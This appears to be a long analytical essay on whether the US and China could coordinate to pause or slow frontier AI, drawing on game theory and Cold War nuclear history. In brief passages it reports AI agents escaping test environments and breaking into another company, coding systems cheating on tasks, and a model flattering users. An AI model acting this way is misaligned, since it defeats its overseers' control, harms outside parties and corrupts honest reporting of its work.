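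Jervis points to another difficulty that remains even if both sides badly want a deal. When one side seems to have little choice but to cooperate, the other can threaten to walk away unless it gets more. Charles de Gaulle got what he wanted from his European Common Market partners by threatening to break up the market. If Washington were plainly more afraid of losing control of AI than Beijing was, Beijing could demand a lot in return for restraint, perhaps chips or concessions over Taiwan.

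### What the United States could do alone and with China

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that states are rational or well informed. They name three risks in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and both countries might lose control of what they build.

Presenting the choice as winning or giving up makes it easy to forget the risk of losing. At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the one urging everybody on.

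They worry that an AI race could lead to war in other ways besides a deliberate attack on data centers. A weaker country might be tempted to automate its nuclear launches, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Secret cyberattacks could also compromise a government's forces without its knowledge, so that it entered a confrontation both sides expected to win. And an AI race would worsen the existing dispute over Taiwan, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

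Advocates of coordination consider loss of control a new risk, and possibly the gravest. It arises from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. A race leaves less time to solve this problem and makes researchers more secretive. It also gives the least cautious participant great influence. If ten projects judge a system too dangerous to build and another disagrees, that project may build it and put them all at risk.

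Their most practical proposal for the United States is to find ways to align AI and share them with everyone, including China. The United States could do this alone, and no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Sharing alignment methods would also signal that the United States did not want a race.

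This step requires no promise from China, so the usual worry about cheating does not arise. The comparison with permissive action links is imperfect, because a lock does not make a warhead more powerful, while a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably would also make it more useful to an army. Some officials would therefore see sharing certain methods as military aid. A government could start with methods for testing whether a system is dangerous, which would probably help a rival's army less.

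The joint safety research that Rendall and colleagues favor could start with bringing more Chinese experts into existing international forums. Such research would raise the odds that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to align it. It would not stop a race, and a country could take part in the research while racing as hard as before.

### Cooperation through repeated play

Institutionalists argue that even states in a prisoner's dilemma can keep cooperating if they interact repeatedly. Jervis (1999), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, says that institutionalists and realists disagree less about how much conflict there is than about how much of it is unnecessary.

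Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) is the best-known statement of the idea. Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner, called tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied whatever the other player had done in the previous round. Axelrod found a similar pattern in the trenches of the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill because the other side could retaliate.

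The mathematics is short. Let T be what a state gets in one round if it races while its rival holds back, R what each gets if both hold back, and P what each gets if both race. Let w be how much the next round counts compared with the present one, from 0 for not at all to 1 for just as much. Suppose that each state holds back until the other races, and after that races forever. A state that keeps the agreement gets R every round, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A state that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

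w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. At that value, keeping the agreement and breaking it are both worth 6. If the future counts for more, the later losses from cheating outweigh the one-time gain.

Oye adds that this works only if states can recognize cheating and respond to it, and that it gets harder with more players. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane explains how international institutions can help even if they cannot enforce rules. They give governments better information about who has kept their promises and make new agreements easier to negotiate. They also make a bad reputation more damaging, since a government that cheats on one agreement will find it harder to get the next.

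Caring a great deal about the future can also make it harder for states to reach an agreement. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have to settle on a particular deal before they can enforce it. If the deal will last for decades, its terms matter more, and each side may hold out for better ones. An AI agreement that fixed the two countries' relative positions for a generation would be easier to enforce than a one-year pause, but probably much harder to sign.

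The historical record also supports this theory less well than the formula suggests. Caroburnett, Galiani and Torrens, in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Not Seem to Work*, observe that states deal with each other repeatedly, yet the record shows cycles of peace, arms races and open conflict, with very little lasting disarmament. The folk theorem is the general result that patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. Limits on AI would require less than disarmament, however, because both countries could keep their armies and nuclear weapons. In the model in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states can limit their military competition, but only up to a point set by the risk of war. A partial agreement on AI seems more compatible with that model than with a hope of general peace.

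### A race with a final winner

Realists also object to applying these arguments to superintelligence, because retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, other countries will not be able to punish it for cheating.

Axelrod's payoffs can be adapted to show how much the prospect of outright victory weakens the case for restraint. Suppose a state values each round at 95 percent of the one before, so that lasting restraint is worth 60, and that cheating for one round has some chance of winning the race outright. A winner gets 5 every round forever, worth 100 in total. If the attempt fails, both sides race from then on, and the cheater's total is 24. Cheating is the better choice if the chance of winning outright is above about 47 percent. If victory were worth 50 a round, a chance of just under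 4 percent would be enough.

Supporters of cooperation can reply that companies work toward superintelligence in stages. They buy chips, build data centers and train a series of systems, each somewhat better than the last, and rivals can watch much of this happen. Jervis's general advice is to break one large transaction into many small ones, so that each party can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it has not. Two governments might agree on a limit for six months, check compliance, and then decide whether to extend it. Cheating in one round would then be unlikely to win the race, and the other side would have time to respond.

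This is a good answer for the early part of a race, but it weakens as the steps become larger or harder to see. A better algorithm needs no new buildings, and in an intelligence explosion the most important steps could happen within weeks inside an existing data center. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very sudden leap is likely to give anyone a decisive advantage. If they are right, states have time to retaliate when progress is gradual but also less reason to race, while a sudden leap offers an advantage large enough to justify cheating, and retaliation may come too late.

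Repeated play therefore can't sustain an agreement all the way to superintelligence. It could give two suspicious governments some record of keeping promises by the time they were close to building it, and each would then think the other more likely to hold back. After that, what they feared from the system would matter more than how they could punish each other later. If both expected to lose control of it, neither would want to build it, even without the threat of later punishment. But if either expected to keep control and win, it would have a reason to break the agreement at the last step, and its rival, knowing this, might break it sooner.

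## The case for speeding up instead of pausing

A government that expects an agreement to collapse near the end has a reason not to sign one. Some people go further and argue that pausing frontier AI development for a time, or even just slowing it (pacing), would be a mistake in itself. They give three main reasons. A country that slows down may hand the lead to a worse rival. A country that hurries now may build a lead that lets it be careful later. And the long approach to AGI may be more dangerous than AGI itself, in which case everyone would be safer getting through it quickly.

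People often conflate two arguments for speeding up that lead to different policies. Some people want to build a lead now so that they can slow down later. Others fear a long approach to advanced AI, so they don't plan to slow down and would want to hurry even if the two countries were not rivals.

### Handing the lead to a worse rival

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays with a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail." He argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence before any authoritarian state did, though he expected restraint eventually. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) quotes his proposal to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win." The United States would promise to leave China's government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence,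 and China would accept common safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

The argument is now common in political debate. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same objection to Anthropic's proposal. Senior Chinese advisers are no keener on slowing down. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount." Opponents of a slowdown in each country can therefore cite the other country's position as proof that it won't stop.

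Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses an example to show how the case for racing can convince even someone who is terrified of AI. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If the rival is going ahead anyway, the country lowers the risk by racing, and it also gets a world it likes better if humanity survives.

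The example depends on the rival being more dangerous, and there is some evidence for that. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese companies guard less against misuse. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help criminals could still pursue goals of its own.

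The United States might be able to slow down without falling behind China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because adding computing power has diminishing returns. The United States could therefore match China's pace with a fraction of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and deploying existing AI.

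Theft could ruin this plan. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal finished models or copy the methods behind them. He sees this as another reason for pacing, which would give American companies time to secure their work.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author object that people who favor racing neglect alternatives such as pacing. Carlsmith thinks that supporters of restraint have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. He thinks they should admit that democracies could lose something real if they regulated themselves while their rivals did not.

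### Building a lead to spend on safety later

Carlsmith calls using a lead to improve safety "burning a lead." A country or company that is far enough ahead can slow down on its own without falling behind. Amodei assumed something like this when he called for slower progress in September 2026, since he wants democracies to slow down by no more than the length of their lead.

Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028 to explain why a large American lead might help. In the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match that year's American systems until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. Companies on both sides then feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China would go best if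 the United States were far ahead.

The worry about a close race is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the United States should develop AI faster. Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips, action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and support for exports of American AI. The first two would extend the American lead mainly by slowing China. The US government could adopt all three and still limit how fast American companies develop more advanced AI. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

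The paper doesn't specify when the United States should use its lead to slow down and work on safety. In its better scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, as American success attracts allies, customers and scientists who extend it further. But the lead doesn't improve safety if the country never uses it to slow down. Carlsmith adds that a country that does slow down has only as much time as its lead provides, which may not be much if everyone has been racing. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months." If making superintelligence safe took an extra two years, even the lead Anthropic hopes for might be too short.

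In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI. He was responding to Amodei's September essay, but his questions apply equally to the 2028 paper. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a better model would give one country power over another. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He says an advantage matters if it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure with AI that American defenses couldn't stop. The advantage also has to work at scale and outlast the next release.

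Anthropic distinguishes competition in model capability from competition in domestic use, worldwide sales and political stability, and considers model capability the most important. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. The argument for building up a lead depends on that lead both giving American companies time for safety work and protecting the country from China. If China did adopt AI faster, a lead of 12 to 24 months in models might provide the time without much protection.

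Bauschard's question about how China would react is harder to answer. He warns that a large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and he cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that considered action against Taiwan as one possible response. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that adversaries might take extreme preventive action even if AI could never overturn the balance of power.

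In Anthropic's better scenario, the American advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage. The scenario also assumes that China makes no serious attempt to stop it, which seems optimistic. Qi quotes Chinese experts who think that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China. To them, a promise to get ahead first and be careful later will sound much like a plan to get ahead. Faster progress would make matters worse, because each month of lead would mean a larger gap in capability.

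### A fast passage through the uncertain years

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a more unusual case for speed in her chapter of the 2025 volume she wrote with colleagues. She starts from Jervis's security dilemma and puts uncertainty at its core. Between 1945 and 1962, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union knew too little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and crises followed in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

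Rivals find progress in AI especially hard to follow because it lies in data, private code and company computers, and companies set their own timetables. Kreps calls the years before AGI the "pre-AGI zone," when states already have systems with some of AGI's abilities, don't know how far their rivals have got, and know that something more powerful is coming. The longer this period lasts, the more chances states have to make a terrible mistake, so she thinks moving quickly but thoughtfully may be safer than dragging development out.

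She also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage, mainly as a forecasting tool. A government considering sanctions or a blockade could use it to estimate the economic damage, the political effects in the other country and the chance that fighting would spread. Rival governments would keep their own systems but could agree on how to test them and how to present the results. If both sides expected roughly the same consequences from a move, they would be less likely to blunder into a war.

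Kreps's argument depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency. She assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, disclosures about models and the amount of computing power in use. Much of the benefit she expects from speed would come from this openness. Fast, secret development would leave states as uncertain as before, with less time to find out what was going on. Slow development would also reduce uncertainty if it were open. Kreps compares fast, open development with slow, murky development, but she gives less attention to slow, open development, which is what supporters of a monitored pause want. Nicholson's railway memorandum had much the same gap.

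Kreps acknowledges that openness will be hard to achieve, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may lose out, and China might prefer secrecy. She hopes for small steps that each side can check, and thinks that models anyone can download would help. But according to Anthropic, leading Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. Anthropic wants American companies to restrict Chinese access as well. Competition seems to be making development less open, which weakens Kreps's argument because it depends on development being both open and fast.

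The case for speeding up depends just as much on when advanced AI will arrive. In 2025, Kreps estimated that full AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2055. On that schedule, faster development could shorten the period of uncertainty by a decade or more. If Anthropic is right to expect transformative AI by 2028, hurrying might save a year, but safety research would lose that year.

Recent progress makes the shorter schedule more plausible. With help from an Anthropic model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Reaching AGI would not necessarily end the uncertainty either. Kreps herself points out that people disagree about what AGI is, so they may not agree that it has arrived. If AGI set off an intelligence explosion, each side's knowledge of the other could go out of date within weeks.

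James Fearon's chapter in the same volume gives a reason to doubt the forecasting tool. He thinks AGI won't be able to predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, or whether a war would turn nuclear, because such events depend on too many small interactions. Kreps could reply that rough probabilities would be enough. She is probably right that better forecasts would prevent some wars that nobody wants, but even accurate forecasts could start a war that one side had come to think necessary. If both countries' systems predicted that the United States would be unassailable in three years, Chinese leaders would learn that they had until then to act.

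She also says little about loss of control. She worries about errors in AI forecasts and about leaders who trust them too much, but she otherwise treats AGI as a tool that does what its users ask. If that is wrong, reaching AGI sooner would leave less time to notice.

### Whether competition cuts corners

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the danger is moving too fast. He says companies already cut corners on safety to keep up with each other, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so first.

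Brundage's other evidence is about testing and security. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. By 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Brundage argues that if companies needed less time because they had become better at testing, they would have released fewer models with problems they knew about or could easily have found. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and coding systems from several companies cheated on the problems they were given. On security, he cites RAND researchers who thought leading companies were years away from being able to keep out a capable foreign government, though those companies expected to build extremely powerful systems much sooner.

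The episodes Parrack describes from the summer of 2026 were more serious. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release then delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The incidents suggest that developers who hurry may not save much time, though they don't show that competition was the cause.

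Most of Brundage's evidence concerns rivalry between companies in the same country, so we can't learn much from it about whether fear of China made them hurry. American regulation might fix much of the problem without an agreement with Beijing. But the evidence does count against Kreps's hope that a fast approach could also be careful. Competing companies had less time for tests that could have helped rivals judge one another's progress.

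Brundage also thinks that speed makes misunderstandings harder to correct. In the 2010 flash crash, automated trading systems drove American stock prices down within minutes. He imagines a "flash war," in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that people can't stop the fighting in time. American and Soviet leaders had years to develop hotlines and ideas about deterrence, whereas a new AI model can change the situation in weeks. He wants shared safety standards, ways to check that companies and countries follow them, and penalties for those that don't, but he doesn't propose a general halt.

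### What a pause would cost

Some objections to a pause have nothing to do with rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what people alive today would lose by waiting. He writes that superintelligence is like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal," the condition being ordinary human mortality, which a safe superintelligence might cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The label fits only in part, because Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. His phrase for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," as quoted by the blog Marginal Revolution in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

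A simple calculation shows what a year's delay has to achieve. Let r be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it now. Let m be the chance of dying from something else during a year of waiting, and d the amount by which a year of safety work lowers r. If superintelligence would remove all other causes of death, and survival is all that matters, waiting a year is better when

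d > m(1 − r)/(1 − m)

Carlsmith puts m, the yearly risk of death, at 0.75 percent, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If r, the risk of AI catastrophe, is 20 percent, a year of delay has to lower it by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent for m, which raises the required reduction to about 2 points. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's number is too high. He also considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when humanity's whole future is at risk. He puts the yearly risk to civilization from other causes at about 0.1 percent, so if the concern is civilization's survival, lowering r by less than 0.1 points would be enough to justify a year's delay.

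Carlsmith expects safety research to beat these figures easily for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades, because the easiest work comes first and later years may add less. He therefore doubts that governments should wait for something like a formal proof of safety. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set roughly this kind of standard, calling for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public supported it. By Carlsmith's reasoning, those running a pause should keep asking whether another year is still justified.

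The drawbacks of a pause also depend on when it begins. A long halt could build up unused progress that then reaches society all at once. Waiting until AI has made biological weapons easier to build would mean pausing during a more dangerous period, which Carlsmith counts as a reason to pause earlier. He would rather have checks at each new level of capability than a single long stop. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the concern that a temporary halt might become a lasting ban. That seems less likely if two governments distrust each other and either can withdraw, though it could happen inside one country.

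Secret development would limit how long a pause could last. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leading developers stopped completely while a secret project kept up that rate, it would catch up as follows:

| Time for the computing power needed to halve | Secret project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power | Secret project with 1 percent |
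|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

A pause might also slow a secret project, since fewer people would be publishing ideas and experiments need computing power, but AI that does research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably maintain a pause for a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety work. The danger of secret projects is therefore a stronger argument against a pause of several decades than against one of two or three years.

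Carlsmith's own greatest worry is that a pause would concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve aircraft without building any, and competing companies can trust it with their secrets. Rival countries have no neutral regulator like this. Carlsmith expects that if the United States had to prove to an international body that its next model was safe, it would assume that its methods would leak to China. Countries might respond by sharing everything in one joint project, or one country might gain enough power to impose the rules on the rest. Either outcome would give a few people enormous power. A race could do that too, so he doesn't consider the danger a decisive argument against a pause.

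### If the rival would slow down too

If Washington had good reason to think that Beijing would match a slowdown, the argument that slowing down hands over the lead would lose most of its force. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction falls to 10 percent if neither country rushes. A country that rushed would raise it to 50 percent, and winning would have to be worth a great deal to make up for the added risk.

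How much it is worth can be put in numbers. Give extinction a value of 0 and a world led by one's own country a value of 1. If both countries hold back, suppose the surviving world is worth the average of the two countries' worlds. Suppose also that the country would finish first if it raced. It should then hold back only if it is at least this confident that its rival will:

| Value of a world led by the rival | Confidence needed |
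|---|---|
| 1 (just as good) | 20 percent |
| 0.5 | 63 percent |
| 0.2 | 91 percent |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | No level is enough |

If a rival is certain to hold back, a country should race only if it values a world led by that rival at less than about 0.11, or nearly as low as extinction. Some people do rate permanent authoritarian rule that low, and for them the argument for racing still holds. For everyone else, the remaining reasons to race are the fear of cheating and Grieco's worry about relative gains.

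If the United States and China agreed to pause, an American lead would lose its main purpose, because the agreement itself would provide the extra time the lead was meant to secure. A lead could still help protect the United States if China cheated, but a larger lead would give China more reason to refuse a pause. Insisting on a large lead first would also use up time that the two countries could have spent slowing down together.

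Kreps's argument doesn't depend on the rival's refusal to slow down, so it still applies, though more narrowly. A joint slowdown that neither side could verify would prolong the uncertainty she fears, probably with secret projects in both countries. If the slowdown included inspections, each side would get much of the information about the other's progress that she wants from a fast approach.

Bostrom's objection applies to a joint pause as much as to one country's, because people would go on dying of old age and disease during either. That is a reason to keep a pause short and to agree at the start on what would end it.

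## The comparison with stockpiling nuclear weapons

Some opponents of a pause in AI development compare it to a hypothetical American decision in the 1950s to stop building nuclear warheads while the Soviet Union continued. Few people think that would have been wise. People who favor faster AI development can also find hope in the comparison, because both countries built enormous arsenals and never fought each other directly.

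The stockpiling argument concerns what two rivals should do once both have the technology. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, but most address other questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2," a comparison about getting a weapon first. Others want an AI agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. People tend to assume the stockpiling argument rather than spell it out, and they draw on at least three different claims about the Cold War.

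### What people claim about the Cold War

The argument about nuclear weapons closest to the debate over an AI pause is that a country that stopped building warheads while its rivals continued would have been open to coercion. The National Institute for Public Policy extends similar reasoning to agreements, arguing that China favors arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make American companies comply. If so, an agreement to stop would amount to the United States stopping alone. The institute compares the cheating it expects to Soviet behavior under nuclear arms control and to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles.

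Another claim is that large arsenals on both sides kept the peace. In TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the "destabilizing pursuit of nuclear monopoly" gave way to the stability of mutual assured destruction, in which either side would be destroyed if it attacked. They expect something similar with AI. They want each state to hold back for fear that rivals would sabotage its project, and they don't conclude that the United States should speed up.

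*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the longer version of their plan with Wang, compares AI today to nuclear physics in 1933. That year the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine," and the next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the idea of a chain reaction. The comparison may be a good one, but nobody had built a nuclear weapon in 1933, so it has little bearing on stockpiling.

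In arguing for fast and open AI development, Kreps claims that the crises of 1945 to 1962 eased once each side's nuclear forces were secure and known to the other.

### How many warheads were enough

Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris of the Federation of American Scientists have published estimates of both stockpiles in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In round numbers:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
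|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,100 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |

The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and the Soviet stockpile in 1986. The American figures are more reliable because the United States has declassified information about the size and condition of its arsenal (Rinaldi, 2026, *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA*). The Soviet figures are outside estimates, and an earlier version of the series put the 1986 peak at about 45,000.

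Neither country needed nearly this many to deter an attack. For that it needed a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, calls this the key strategic consideration in nuclear deterrence. In the 1960s, Pentagon analysts estimated what one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union if they reached their targets. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had both worked there, gave the results in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971):

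| Warheads that arrive | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 percent | 59 percent |
| 200 | 21 percent | 72 percent |
| 400 | 30 percent | 76 percent |
| 800 | 39 percent | 77 percent |
| 1,600 | 47 percent | 77 percent |

After about 400 warheads, an attacker runs out of large targets. Quadrupling the number to 1,600 would destroy almost no additional industry. It would raise deaths from 30 to 47 percent of the population, but a government willing to risk losing 30 percent of its people seems unlikely to be deterred by the higher figure.

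How many warheads a country has to own depends on how many would get through after a surprise attack. Let D be the number that must arrive, s the share that would survive the attack, and q the share of survivors that would work and reach their targets. The country then needs

N = D/(s × q)

If D is 400, s is one half and q is 80 percent, N is 1,000. N rises to 5,000 if only 10 percent would survive, and to 50,000, more than either country ever had, if only 1 percent would. A government that fears a surprise attack therefore gains far more by hiding its missiles in submarines than by adding warheads at bases the enemy can hit. Most real warheads are smaller than a megaton, so the number needed would differ. But Britain, France and, for decades, China all relied on a few hundred warheads or fewer.

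The superpowers built more nuclear weapons partly because they targeted each other's weapons as well as cities, and because their armies wanted short-range warheads for a war in Europe. They also overestimated each other.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American missile tests that year failed. In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel of government advisers, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. The fear was that a few hundred Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States little to retaliate with.

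*Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws on Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, describes the fear of a missile gap when he was a young analyst at RAND. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks. He didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev added to the alarm by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

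In 1961 American intelligence, which by then had spy satellite photographs, found four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40. Khrushchev had been bluffing. Ellsberg reasoned that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the three years when they might have given it a decisive first strike, and had chosen not to. This made him doubt his assumption that Soviet leaders were bent on conquest as Hitler had been.

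The American build-up went ahead anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and hundreds more on submarines. That year Robert McNamara, defense secretary since 1961, said in a speech that this was more than the country needed, and that it would have built fewer if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. By then the Soviet Union was rapidly building its own missiles.

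Similar mistakes had happened before. From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and produced only 93 in total. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb worried that Germany would get one first, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a full program.

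The missile gap shows that a country can race hard against a rival that is not racing, and keep going after learning the truth. Rendall and colleagues' finding that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence ought to carry some weight for that reason. But a feared rival can also move faster than expected. American officials once expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. When the Soviets tested one in 1949, some senior Americans at first refused to believe the evidence, according to a commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

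### Did stopping alone invite coercion?

The American and Soviet stockpiles provide a rough test. Between 1967 and 1986, the American total fell by a quarter while the Soviet total rose almost fivefold. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in the late 1970s but gained no power to dictate to it. However, the United States kept improving its weapons and put several warheads on each of many long-range missiles. A defender of the comparison can fairly reply that the United States stayed safe because it never stopped developing better weapons, and that a pause on frontier AI would require stopping the equivalent work.

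Even with a huge nuclear lead, the United States found it hard to make other countries obey. Stalin blockaded West Berlin while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, which lasted until August 1949. In 1950 China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent its army to fight American forces in Korea. In his Hoover Institution paper, Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because carrying it out risked Armageddon.

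Biological weapons are a more direct case of one side stopping. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stock. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them but, assuming the Americans would cheat, went on to run the largest biological weapons program in history. A rival did exploit American restraint, much as the National Institute for Public Policy fears China would with AI. But this did not expose the United States to coercion, because it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Whether nuclear weapons would also protect a country that fell behind in AI depends on whether AI could defeat them.

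The best evidence for the coercion argument comes from the Soviet side. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, revealed in a speech that the United States knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the shortage, and then had to take them out. Soviet leaders seem to have decided never to be so weak again, although historians still argue over how much American superiority mattered to the outcome, since Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

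So a state that holds back can feel exposed. The Cuban missile crisis is also a warning to the state that is ahead, because the weaker side took an enormous risk to catch up.

### Did large arsenals keep the peace?

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war, probably in part because they feared nuclear weapons. The size of their arsenals is a much weaker explanation. The peace held when the Soviet Union had 3,300 warheads and when it had 40,000, and it has held since the United States and Russia cut their stockpiles by close to 90 percent from their peaks. Waltz, who argued for decades that nuclear weapons prevent war between great powers, thought a small force would be enough if it could survive an attack.

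Luck may also have played a large part in keeping the peace. Kennedy later put the odds of war over Cuba at "between one in three and even." In 1983, when both arsenals were enormous, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be mistaken. More warheads would not have made that night any safer. Rinaldi observes that learning to live with a dangerous technology is different from removing the threat. If the chance of nuclear war had been only 1 percent a year, the world would still have had about a 64 percent chance of avoiding one for 45 years (0.99^45 ≈ 0.64). A single peaceful run is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement was safe.

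### Did security and knowledge end the crises?

The record best supports the claim that the crises eased once each side's forces were secure and known to the other. In the early 1960s satellites gave Washington a much better view of Soviet forces, and missile submarines began to make retaliation harder to prevent. In 1963 the two governments set up a hotline and agreed to stop nuclear tests above ground. They had serious confrontations later, notably during the Middle East war of 1973, but none quite as serious as the Cuban missile crisis.

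But relations improved in 1963, several years before the Soviet Union had a large force that could be expected to survive an American attack. The fright of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis may have done more than submarines to make leaders careful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a different account, in which the American advantage largely disappeared from the early 1960s, mutual assured destruction followed, and the resulting instability led both sides to arms control. The United States still had almost eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, but by then the Soviet Union could do terrible damage in return and was gaining the means to do much more.

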